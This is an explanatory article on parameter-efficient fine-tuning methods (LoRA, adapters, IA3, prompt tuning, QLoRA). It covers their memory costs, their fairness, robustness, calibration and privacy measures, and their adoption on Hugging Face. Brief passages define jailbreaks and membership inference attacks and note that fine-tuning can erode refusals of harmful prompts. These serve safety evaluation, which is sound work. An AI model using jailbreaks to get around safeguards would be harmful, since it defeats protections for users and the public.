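# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and its side effects on fairness, robustness and privacy

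## What is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and what would count as a cost to trustworthiness?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) adapts a large trained model to a new task by training a small number of parameters while the rest stay fixed. Its best-known forms are LoRA, adapters and prompt tuning. All of them need far less memory than retraining the whole model, which makes them attractive to organisations with modest hardware. In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) worry that practitioners choose LoRA for its efficiency alone and then use the resulting models for credit scoring, loan approval or hiring. A cost to trustworthiness would be a harm that a test of overall accuracy misses. The model might serve some groups worse, answer harmful requests more readily, be easier to fool, be wrongly confident or leak its training data.

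### What training does, and what it keeps in memory

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Pretraining starts with random weights and adjusts them by running the model over an enormous body of text. After each batch of text, the training software computes the loss, a number that is high when the predictions were bad. It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Finally, it moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction. The new weights are θ − η∇L, where θ is the old weights, ∇L is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 whose gradient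 is 2 becomes 0.48.

Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a much smaller dataset, starting from weights that are already good. The base model is the trained model before fine-tuning, whether or not it can already follow instructions. In full fine-tuning, every weight of the base model may change.

The difficulty is usually memory. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) points out that a small dataset does not take much computation, but the hardware still has to hold the whole model and the data that training adds. *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (2025) divides the total into the weights, the gradients, the optimiser state and the activations. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight as its state, one of recent gradients and one of their squares.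 Activations are the network's intermediate results, which the software reuses to compute the gradients.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) estimates the memory needed to train a model with 7 billion parameters, excluding activations. The table breaks the estimate into its parts and compares full fine-tuning with training only 1% as many parameters.

| Held in memory | Full fine-tuning | 1% trained, the rest frozen |
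|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, 2 bytes each | none | 14 GB |
| Trained weights, 4 bytes each | 28 GB | 0.28 GB |
| Gradients, 4 bytes per trained weight | 28 GB | 0.28 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 8 bytes per trained weight | 56 GB | 0.56 GB |
| Total | 112 GB | about 15 GB |

Some of that saving comes from storing the frozen weights at lower precision. If they took 4 bytes each, the second total would be about 29 GB, still roughly a quarter of the first.

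*ChunkFT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the memory needed to tune Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on graphics cards with 80 GB of memory. Ordinary full fine-tuning ran out of memory even with one example at a time, while LoRA needed about 14 GB. With 64 examples at a time, LoRA needed 65 GB, because activations grow with the batch and freezing weights does not remove them. The paper's own method, also called ChunkFT, updates every weight, but only one slice of the model at a time. It also needed about 14 GB, and it took 4,480 seconds on a job that took LoRA 3,653. Memory is therefore no longer a decisive argument against full fine-tuning at this size, though it was for most of the period in which parameter-efficient methods spread. Ding and colleagues attribute the lack of direct comparisons with LoRA to the expense of full fine-tuning.

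### A frozen base and a small trained part

Every PEFT method freezes all or nearly all of the base model's weights and trains a small set of parameters, which may be new or taken from the base model. The frozen weights still contribute to every prediction, but training doesn't update them, so the software need not store gradients or optimiser averages for them. Users can save the trained parameters in a separate adapter file, often much smaller than the base model, and share it on its own. The methods differ in where the trainable parameters sit and how they affect the computation, as the next section explains.

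Full fine-tuning can in principle produce any model that the weights allow, but a PEFT method can produce only some of those models. If the task needs a change outside that set, the tuned model will fit the data less well. The fit may suffer more for some people in the data than for others, which is why PEFT raises a concern about fairness.

### Five properties and their measures

Subgroup fairness is how evenly accuracy and errors are spread across groups of people. The simplest measures are the accuracy for the worst-served group and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. Two others are common for yes-or-no classifiers. Demographic parity difference is the gap between two groups in the share of positive predictions. Equalised odds difference, which takes the true answers into account, is the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. Suppose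 a hate-speech filter flags 30% of posts about one religion and 20% of posts about another. The demographic parity difference is 0.10. If the filter catches 90% of the hateful posts about the first religion and 85% about the second, and wrongly flags 12% and 4% of the harmless ones, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.08, so the equalised odds difference is 0.08. A perfect filter would have an equalised odds difference of zero, but its demographic parity difference would be above zero if a larger share of the posts about one religion were hateful.

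Developers train many chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Testers measure this by sending a set of harmful prompts and counting how many the model answers. Some also add a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs change. Its best-studied form concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often almost imperceptibly, to cause a mistake. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) measures the drop in accuracy from clean inputs to altered ones. A classifier that falls from 92% to 61% has a drop of 31 points. A smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier, since one that falls from 60% to 45% drops only 15 points but is less accurate on both kinds of input.

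Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. For example, 100 predictions might fall into two bins. The first has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 51 (85%) are right. The second has 40 with an average confidence of 65%, of which 26 (65%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The overall error can be low even when a model is poorly calibrated for particular groups, because overconfidence about one group and underconfidence about another can cancel within a bin.

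Privacy here mainly means the privacy of the people in the training data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set. Membership alone is sensitive if the set consists of, say, patients at one clinic. The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the record and guesses "member" when the loss is low, because training lowers the loss on the records it uses. But some records are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. Stronger attacks therefore set a separate threshold for each record, and *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that this is a large improvement.

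In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue for scoring these attacks by their true positive rate at a low false positive rate rather than by average accuracy. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, with the threshold set so that only 10 of the others (1%) are wrongly flagged. If the attack also flags 50 of the training records, its true positive rate is 5%, compared with 1% for random guessing. It is right about 50 members and 990 non-members, so its accuracy is 52%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. But 50 of the 60 flagged records are training records, so the attacker can be about 83% sure of each one. Carlini and colleagues prefer a stricter limit of 0.1% false positives or fewer. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes scoring at low false positive rates as the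 usual practice.

### Worse than the base model, or worse than full fine-tuning?

A model tuned with PEFT can be worse on each of these properties than the base model, or worse than a model fully fine-tuned on the same data. Discussions of PEFT often conflate these two comparisons. The first matters to someone about to deploy the tuned model, and the second to someone choosing a tuning method.

Suppose a base model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts. After LoRA training on a harmless dataset it refuses 80, and after full fine-tuning on the same dataset it refuses 70. The LoRA model is less safe than its base, but the 15 lost refusals shouldn't count as a cost of parameter efficiency. Fine-tuning caused the loss, and LoRA kept it smaller than the 25 refusals lost with full fine-tuning.

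Much of the evidence on safety compares tuned models with their base models. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tuned four chat models with four PEFT methods and compared 235 conversational variants with the models they started from. This design can reveal harm and rank the PEFT methods, but it includes no fully fine-tuned model, so it cannot show whether full fine-tuning would have done less harm.

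The second comparison can mislead if the LoRA model is worse at its task, because it will probably be worse for some groups too, and the gap may close with a higher learning rate or more training. Ding and colleagues therefore compared LoRA and full fine-tuning in settings where the two performed about equally well on the task (matched utility). For membership inference, they matched the training loss, because a model that fits its training data more closely tends to leak more about it. Only a comparison with full fine-tuning, on the same data and at matched utility, isolates a cost of parameter efficiency. Equal results still don't show that LoRA is safe, since both models may be unacceptable.

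### Why researchers expected a cost

Ding and colleagues based their suspicion on an analogy between LoRA and two older techniques, pruning and differentially private training. All three restrict what a model can fit, though LoRA does so only during fine-tuning. Researchers had found that the older two could keep overall accuracy high while hurting minority groups.

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by deleting its less important weights. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) pruned a network that classified faces by ethnicity. As they removed more weights, accuracy held steady or rose for the largest group, White, with 42% of the images, but fell sharply for the smallest, a mixed category with 7%. They attribute this to differences in the groups' gradients. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples sum to roughly zero.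 If one group has 600 people and another has 100, their total gradients must roughly cancel, so the average gradient in the smaller group is about six times as large. A large gradient means that the group's loss is sensitive to changes in the weights, including those made by pruning. Their theorem gives only an upper limit on the harm to each group, so it doesn't guarantee that a smaller group will suffer more.

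Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of training. The standard method is DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and then adds random noise to the sum. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested DP-SGD on handwritten digits after cutting the examples of "8" from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on "8" and 99% on "2", a digit with its full share of examples. With DP-SGD, accuracy fell to 77% on "8" and 98% on "2". Either clipping or noise alone gave 93% on "8", so most of the loss came from combining them. Clipping shortens the rare digit's gradients most because they are large, and with only two or three examples per batch, their sum is small relative to the noise.

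Later work weakens this half of the analogy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that the extra loss did not always fall on the minority in Adult and Dutch, two datasets of personal records. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) privately fine-tuned a network on chest X-rays after it had been pretrained on everyday photographs. Its disparities across age, sex and race were not systematically worse than those of a non-private model, and it scored 79.5% overall against the non-private model's 81.1% on a standard measure of ranking quality. Together, these results suggest that small groups suffer when the restriction leaves a model visibly underfitted, and that a good pretrained starting point can prevent this. It may not always do so,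 since Xu and Chen (2026) show in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* that, for a simple type of network, pretraining helps less as the private data diverge from the pretraining data.

PEFT by definition starts from a pretrained model, so it is closer to the X-ray case than to the digits. Unlike pruning, which removes something the network had already learned, PEFT leaves the base model in place and limits only what is newly learned. When Ding and colleagues tested PEFT directly, they found no consistent penalty for any group.

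### The opposite expectation

There was also reason to hope that low-rank weights would improve robustness. A weight matrix has low rank when all its rows are mixtures of the same few patterns. Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that pushing networks towards low-rank, sparse weights made them considerably harder to fool, though still easier to fool than networks trained on adversarial examples. Roughly, real data vary in only a few directions, while an attacker can change an input in any direction, so a network that ignores the unused directions leaves the attacker fewer ways to change its output. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, took a related approach, using low-rank representations of the data to get stronger guarantees of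 robustness.

The evidence since then is mixed. Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, observed the reverse in networks trained with low-rank weights. The remaining parameters compensated for the missing ones by stretching the input enormously in some directions, so a small disturbance along one of those directions became a large one. Asante and colleagues replaced the weights of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with low-rank approximations, using three methods. The compressed models leaked less training data and mostly lost less accuracy under attack, but fairness got worse with two of the methods and barely changed with the third.

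However, all of these networks had low-rank weights or representations throughout, whereas LoRA makes only the update low-rank. The frozen weight matrix keeps its full rank, and the sum of the two usually does too. An adversarial perturbation in a direction that the update does not affect still passes through the base model's weights, so the robustness argument needs to be tested on LoRA-tuned models before it can be applied to them.

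## How do LoRA, adapters and prompt tuning change a model?

Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. LoRA adds a correction to some of a model's weight matrices. Bottleneck adapters add small networks between its layers, while prompt tuning leaves the network unchanged and feeds it trained vectors along with the text. The choice of method determines what training can alter and whether a user can later remove the change.

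### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that it looks up in a trained table. The length of this vector is the model's width. Suppose a model has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, roughly the dimensions of Llama 2 7B. A sentence of ten tokens enters the first layer as ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and every layer turns them into ten new vectors of the same length.

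Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it (in most current models, itself and earlier tokens). It converts these comparisons into shares that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In "The bank raised its rates", the query for "its" might closely match the key for "bank", so most of what "its" receives would come from the value for "bank". A fourth matrix, the output projection, transforms the result.

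A feed-forward network then works on each token separately. One matrix expands the vector, often to four times its length, a nonlinear function acts on each number, and another matrix returns the vector to its original length. The nonlinear function can be as simple as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the vector they received, which is called a residual connection. In the example model, attention has about 67 million weights per layer and the feed-forward network about 134 million, for a combined 6.4 billion over all 32 layers.

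### LoRA's two small matrices

Earlier work had shown that training could adapt a pretrained language model even when it could move the weights in relatively few directions. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed from this that the change in each weight matrix during fine-tuning might be simple too, in the sense of having low rank. LoRA forces it to be. It replaces a weight matrix W with

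W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W has d rows and k columns and stays frozen. Training changes only B, which has d rows and r columns, and A, which has r rows and k columns. The user picks the rank r, which is usually small, and a constant α that scales the update.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, A turns an input of 4,096 numbers into 8, and B turns those 8 back into 4,096, which the model scales and adds to the usual output. Each of B's eight columns is a fixed direction in which the output can move, and the eight numbers from A set how far it moves in each direction. In a smaller example with rank 1 and vectors of three numbers, suppose A is the row (0.5, −1, 0), B is the column (1, 0, 2), and the scaling factor α/r is 1. The update can then add only multiples of (1, 0, 2) to the output. For the input (4, 1, 3), A gives 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1, so the update adds (1, 0, 2). For the input (2,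 1, 7), A gives 0, so the update adds nothing.

At rank 8, A and B hold 32,768 numbers each, or 65,536 together. W holds 16,777,216, so LoRA trains 1 parameter for every 256 in the matrix. At rank r, LoRA trains r(d + k) parameters for a d × k matrix, while full fine-tuning trains all d × k.

Rank limits the complexity of the update but not its magnitude. Training can make the entries of A and B large, and even a rank-1 update could produce an output much larger than W's on the inputs it responds to. A small adapter file can therefore change the model's behaviour substantially.

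A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model is initially identical to its base. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for B is proportional to the output of A and the gradient for A is proportional to B. With only B at zero, the first training step changes B alone, and A starts changing at the second.

LoRA divides BA by r so that users can change the rank without retuning everything else. BA is a sum of r rank-1 products, one for each column of B and the matching row of A, and dividing by r turns it into an average. This keeps the expected size of the first update the same at any rank. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments with α fixed at 32, in which the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

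The same value of α can mean different scaling in different papers, because they write the formula differently. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) gives the update as αBA, without dividing α by the rank, and sets both to 16. Taken literally, this formula multiplies BA by 16, whereas the original formula of Hu and colleagues multiplies it by 1. Common LoRA software follows the original formula, so the multiplier was more likely 1.

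The user also chooses which matrices to update. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and left the feed-forward networks frozen, partly for simplicity. In the example model, rank-8 updates to the query and value matrices have 65,536 × 2 × 32 = 4,194,304 parameters, about 0.07% of the weights. At two bytes each, they fill an 8.4 MB file, while the model takes about 13 GB. Updating all four attention matrices and both feed-forward matrices in every layer would require about 18.9 million parameters.

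In its original tests, LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, it averaged 89.0 with RoBERTa-large, against 88.9 for full fine-tuning. With the larger DeBERTa XXL, it averaged 91.3 against 91.1 while training only 4.7 million of the model's 1.5 billion parameters. However, Hu and colleagues took the full fine-tuning scores from earlier publications instead of running and tuning that baseline themselves. With GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and sped up training by 25%. Thinking Machines later found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but falls behind when the data exceed its capacity.

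### Merging an update into the weights

The product BA has the same shape as W, so a user can compute W + (α/r)BA once and store the result in place of W. The merged model has the same structure as the base model and runs at the same speed. A user who keeps A and B can later subtract the update (α/r)BA to recover W, apart from rounding errors, and then add the update for another task.

Keeping the update separate lets users build many small LoRA models on one frozen base, according to the *LoRA* documentation page from Hugging Face, the company behind a popular PEFT library. Hu and colleagues needed 35 MB per task instead of 350 GB when they used rank-4 updates to GPT-3's query and value matrices. A hundred tuned models would take about 354 GB including the shared base, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. A server can also hold many updates in memory and apply different ones to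 different requests in the same batch. Thinking Machines notes that vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, can do this.

Keeping the update separate adds some computation, so Hugging Face suggests merging it into the base model when speed matters. But a merged model is as large as the base and fixed to one task. It also has no adapter file to inspect or delete, so someone who downloads it can find the update only by comparing the merged weights with those of the base model.

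### Bottleneck adapters

Adapters are older than LoRA. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, took the idea from image recognition and designed a version for transformers. Their adapter receives a vector h of width d. A down-projection matrix shrinks it to m numbers, where m is much smaller than d, a nonlinear function f acts on each of them, and an up-projection matrix expands the result back to d numbers. A residual connection then adds the original vector. Leaving out the bias terms, which are trained constants, the output is

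h′ = h + W_up f(W_down h)

An adapter resembles LoRA's A and B with a nonlinear function between them. It also acts at a different point. LoRA's update runs alongside a weight matrix and receives the same input, while an adapter modifies the output of attention or the feed-forward network. Houlsby and colleagues put one adapter after each of those two parts in every layer.

They initialise the projections close to zero, so that h′ is nearly equal to h and the model starts out almost unchanged. Training sometimes failed when they started further from zero. They also retrain the layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale the vectors between parts of the network. The base model therefore isn't completely frozen, and removing the adapters means restoring the original values of these parameters as well.

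One adapter has 2md + d + m parameters, including biases. With a bottleneck of m = 8 and a width of d = 4,096, each adapter has 69,640 parameters. The 64 adapters in the example model have 4,456,960 in total, close to the total for rank-8 LoRA on two matrices per layer. A bottleneck of 64 raises the total to 33.8 million. *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024) describes a later design, the Pfeiffer adapter, which keeps only the adapter after the feed-forward network. Its designers found that it performed as well as the earlier design with half as many modules.

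In 2019 Houlsby and colleagues reported that BERT with adapters averaged 80.0 on GLUE, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many parameters per task. On 17 other classification datasets, adapters averaged 73.3% and full fine-tuning averaged 73.7%.

An adapter can't be merged into the model's weights, because it contains a nonlinear function and no single matrix can reproduce its effect on every input. It therefore has to run every time the model does. The extra arithmetic is small, but graphics cards get their speed from doing many calculations at once, and an adapter can't start until the part before it has finished. In GPT-2 medium, Hu and colleagues found that adapters of the original design raised the time for a single 128-token input from 19.8 to 25.8 milliseconds, or 30%. When the model processed 16 inputs of 256 tokens at once, adapters of the same size added only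 8%, because the card had more work to do in parallel.

### IA3's rescaling vectors

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced IA3, which trains vectors rather than matrices and multiplies some of the model's activations by them, element by element. Each layer has one trained vector for the keys, one for the values and one for the expanded activations inside the feed-forward network. All the entries start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. After training, an entry of 1.2 strengthens a feature by a fifth, 0 switches it off, and a negative entry reverses its sign. Unlike LoRA, IA3 can't mix features within a vector, so it works by rescaling features the base model already computes.

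In the example model, each layer needs 4,096 + 4,096 + 16,384 = 24,576 trained numbers, for a total of 786,432.

IA3 can also be merged into the model's weights. Multiplying one output of a matrix by 1.2 is the same as multiplying the corresponding row by 1.2, so the vectors for keys and values can be merged into the key and value matrices. The feed-forward vector comes after the nonlinear function, so it can't be merged into the matrix before it, but it can be merged into the matrix after it by scaling that matrix's columns. Liu, Tam and colleagues are therefore right that an IA3 model for a single task can run with no extra computation, contrary to the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), which concludes that the feed-forward vector adds a small amount.

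The tests of IA3 used very small datasets of 20 to 70 examples and a 3-billion-parameter model called T0-3B. Across nine datasets, IA3 reached 64.6%, against 63.3% for full fine-tuning. None of the other PEFT methods tested, including LoRA, beat full fine-tuning. Such small datasets suit a method that can change the model only slightly, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

Taraghi and colleagues, whose safety results come up later, group LoRA and IA3 together as "adapter-based" methods, although neither inserts a bottleneck adapter.

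### Training the input instead of the network

A written prompt changes what a language model does without changing its weights. Prompt tuning does the same with a trained prompt. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put trainable vectors in front of the embedded text. Training backpropagates the loss through the frozen model and updates only these vectors. They can take any value, whereas a written prompt has to use embeddings from the model's vocabulary. A prompt of 20 vectors in a model of width 4,096 has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 parameters, about a fiftieth as many as LoRA in the example above.

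These vectors influence the output through attention. In every layer, the frozen matrices compute keys and values for them, as they do for ordinary tokens, and the text tokens can attend to them. If 30% of a text token's attention goes to the trained vectors, the result is 0.7 times what the text alone would have given, plus 0.3 times a weighted average of the trained vectors' values. The attention to each text token shrinks in the same proportion, so within that layer the prompt can't shift attention from "bank" to "raised". But the token enters the next layer with a different vector, which changes its query, key and value there, so the effect can build up through the network.

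Lester and colleagues found that this was enough only in large models. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, prompt tuning trailed full fine-tuning at smaller sizes and matched it at 11 billion parameters. The largest model performed well even with a single trained vector, while most of the smaller ones needed more, with little gain beyond 20. The vocabulary words nearest to a trained vector often formed tight clusters, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the prompts as a whole did not read as instructions, so an auditor can't tell what a trained prompt does just by reading it.

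Prefix tuning, which came slightly before prompt tuning, adds trained keys and values to every layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) train these keys and values directly, instead of letting the frozen matrices compute them from vectors at the input. With 20 prefix positions, the example model needs 20 × 32 × 2 × 4,096 = 5,242,880 trained parameters, 64 times as many as the 20-vector prompt and slightly more than rank-8 LoRA. Training these parameters directly proved unstable, so Li and Liang generate them with an auxiliary network during training and discard the network afterwards.

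Prefix tuning matched full fine-tuning at turning tables of data into text while training only 0.1% as many parameters as the model has. On summarising news articles, it scored 35.05 on a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, against 37.25 for full fine-tuning. Training 2% as many parameters raised its score only to 36.05. Hu and colleagues found prefix tuning hard to optimise, since adding parameters sometimes made it perform worse.

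*GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced P-tuning, which also trains vectors at the input but can place them among the words of a template instead of only at the front. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) explains that a small network, the prompt encoder, generates the vectors during training so that they can depend on one another. The encoder's output doesn't depend on the user's text, so the software can compute the vectors once and store them.

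The survey describes P-tuning as a method for frozen models, which is how people generally use it for PEFT. But Lester and colleagues point out that the original work's strong SuperGLUE results required training the main model along with the prompt, so those scores don't measure what the prompt can do alone. *P-Tuning v2* (2021) presents a successor that puts trained vectors in every layer, much like prefix tuning. This version matched full fine-tuning in smaller models, where prompts at the input alone did poorly.

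### QLoRA and other later versions

LoRA removes most of the memory that training adds, but the frozen weights still have to fit on the graphics card. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) shrinks these weights by quantising them, which means storing each one with fewer bits. It uses 4 bits instead of 16, so a stored weight can take only 16 different values.

The software divides the weights into blocks of 64, divides each block by its largest absolute value to bring the weights between −1 and 1, and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. In a block whose largest weight is 0.8, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.25, which is rounded to the nearest level, about 0.246. Multiplying by 0.8 then gives 0.197. The levels are closer together near zero because trained weights roughly follow a bell curve and most of them are there. The software also has to store each block's largest absolute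 value, which adds half a bit per weight. Quantising these values as well cuts this to 0.127 bits, which saves about 3 GB in a model with 65 billion parameters.

Whenever the model uses a 4-bit matrix, the software converts it back to 16 bits, multiplies the input by it, and adds the output of the LoRA matrices, which stay at 16 bits. Gradients pass back through the frozen matrix to reach A and B but don't update the 4-bit weights. If the graphics card runs short of memory, the software temporarily moves the optimiser's averages to the computer's main memory. These techniques let Dettmers and colleagues tune a 65-billion-parameter model in under 48 GB of memory, whereas full fine-tuning at 16 bits would have needed more than 780 GB.

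In the QLoRA paper's memory breakdown for a 7-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit base takes 5,048 MB and the LoRA parameters take 26 MB. Training fewer parameters would save almost no memory, so QLoRA applies LoRA to all the linear layers instead of only the query and value matrices. In the paper's test, QLoRA needed this to match full fine-tuning, and the rank made no difference.

The QLoRA paper's best chatbot, Guanaco, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a set of questions when GPT-4 judged the answers. The paper also concludes that chatbot benchmarks of the time could not measure performance reliably, so the figure is mostly of historical interest.

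A QLoRA-tuned model differs from the original base model in both the rounding and the trained update. If it refuses fewer harmful requests or treats groups less evenly than the original, the rounding may be the cause. Testing the quantised base before training would separate the two effects. Merging is also less straightforward than with ordinary LoRA. *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models* (2024) notes that QLoRA doesn't directly produce a quantised tuned model. The user can convert the base to 16 bits and add the update, but rounding the result back to 4 bits can erase changes smaller than the gaps between levels.

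Hugging Face's library also supports several newer versions of LoRA. Rank-stabilised LoRA (rsLoRA) divides α by the square root of r instead of by r. With r = 256 and α = 32, the multiplier is 2 instead of 0.125, which gives a high-rank update more influence. Weight-decomposed LoRA (DoRA) separates the direction of the weights from their magnitude, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*. Ordinary LoRA matrices change the direction, and a separate trained parameter sets the magnitude. This can help, especially at low ranks. DoRA is slower than plain LoRA when the update stays separate, so the documentation recommends merging it into the model's weights.

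### What each method can alter, and at what cost

The parameter counts below are for the example model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Removing a method's trained parts restores the base model only if the user still has the original weights.

| Method | What training can alter | Trained parameters | Merge or remove? | Cost at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Chosen weight matrices, within the limit set by the rank | 4,194,304 (rank 8, query and value) | Both | None if merged, some extra computation if separate |
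| QLoRA | The same, on top of a 4-bit base | 4,194,304 (same settings) | Removable, but merging gives a 16-bit model | Converting the 4-bit weights at each use, plus LoRA's computation |
| Bottleneck adapters | The outputs of attention and feed-forward networks, plus layer normalisation | 4,456,960 (bottleneck 8, adapters only) | Removable, not mergeable | Extra steps in sequence, from a few per cent to 30% more time in GPT-2 medium |
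| IA3 | The strength and sign of keys, values and feed-forward activations | 786,432 | Both | None if merged, a few multiplications if separate |
| Prompt tuning | Only the vectors placed before the text | 81,920 (20 vectors) | Removable, not mergeable | 20 extra positions to process |
| Prefix tuning | Extra keys and values in every layer | 5,242,880 (20 positions) | Removable, not mergeable | 20 extra keys and values per layer |
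| P-tuning | Vectors placed before or among the words | 81,920 (20 vectors), plus the prompt encoder in training | Removable, not mergeable | 20 extra positions to process |

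## Who uses these methods, and with what settings?

The best public record of how people use PEFT is the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone can publish models, adapter files and datasets. Taraghi and colleagues collected the metadata of 834,963 models there to base their experiments on the most common methods and settings. They found 49,982 adapter repositories with a valid configuration file, which records the method and its settings. Of these, 96% used LoRA.

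| Method | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 48,007 | 96.0% |
| Prompt tuning | 640 | 1.3% |
| Prefix tuning | 608 | 1.2% |
| P-tuning | 448 | 0.9% |
| IA3 | 100 | 0.2% |
| All others (by subtraction) | 179 | 0.4% |

Bottleneck adapters are not among the five most common methods. However, the search could have missed adapters that people made with other software, because it covered only repositories with the tag and configuration file of Hugging Face's PEFT library.

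Taraghi and colleagues place their study in 2024, so the snapshot probably dates from that year. LoRA's share is even higher in newer counts from narrower samples. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) examined 20,834 model cards (publishers' descriptions of their models) that each mentioned exactly one PEFT method, and 98.4% of them mentioned LoRA. Kliukovkin's *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) looked at adapters for seven widely used language models on 24 November 2026. Of the 7,077 repositories with a readable configuration, 7,051 (99.6%) had a valid LoRA configuration. Kliukovkin also cites a snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories from work on ServerlessLoRA, a 2025 system for running adapters. That is about three times the earlier total, though the two counts may have used different criteria.

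In the 2024 census, Alibaba's Qwen was the most common family of base models, with 27% of the repositories. Meta's Llama had 13%, Google's Gemma 11%, Mistral 8% and OpenAI's old GPT-2 4%. Taraghi and colleagues grouped models by name, so they would not have counted a Llama derivative with a different name as Llama.

These counts miss updates that publishers merged into the weights before uploading, because a merged model has no adapter file. They also miss companies' private models and the adapters inside commercial services. The counts probably understate LoRA's share, since users can merge a LoRA update but not a trained prompt or prefix. The census covers only PEFT, so it doesn't measure how often people choose PEFT over full fine-tuning.

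The number of repositories is also a poor measure of how much people use these methods, because a few adapters get a large share of the downloads. In Kliukovkin's sample, 1% of the adapters received 30% of the previous month's downloads.

### Ranks and target matrices

The most common LoRA settings in the 2024 census were a rank of 4, an α of 16 and a dropout rate of 0.1, and Taraghi and colleagues used these in their experiments. At this rate, dropout sets a random tenth of the inputs to the LoRA matrices to zero at each training step, which makes the update less likely to depend too heavily on any one of them. With the usual α/r scaling, this rank and α multiply BA by 4. The next most common ranks were 8 and 16.

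In Kliukovkin's 2026 sample, the median rank was 16. About 41% of the adapters had rank 16, 21% had rank 32, 19% had rank 64 and 12% had rank 8. Another 2% had ranks above 128, so at most about 5% had rank 4. Adapters for larger models tended to have higher ranks, with a median of 64 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Users may have moved to higher ranks since 2024, but the two samples cover different base models, and a few prolific publishers can skew the figures. Ten accounts contributed 32% of the newer sample, which also includes duplicates and successive saves from the same training run.

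Most users now adapt far more of the network than Hu and colleagues did. Three quarters of the adapters in the 2026 sample changed all seven attention and feed-forward weight matrices in each layer (these models have three feed-forward matrices per layer instead of two). Fewer than a tenth changed only the query and value matrices. For Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-16 update to all seven matrices has about 41.9 million parameters, or 0.5% of the model. This is ten times as many as the rank-8 update to two matrices in the earlier example. At four bytes each, the parameters fill 160 MiB, the median file size Kliukovkin found in adapters for models of that size.

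### From documentation assistants to image generators

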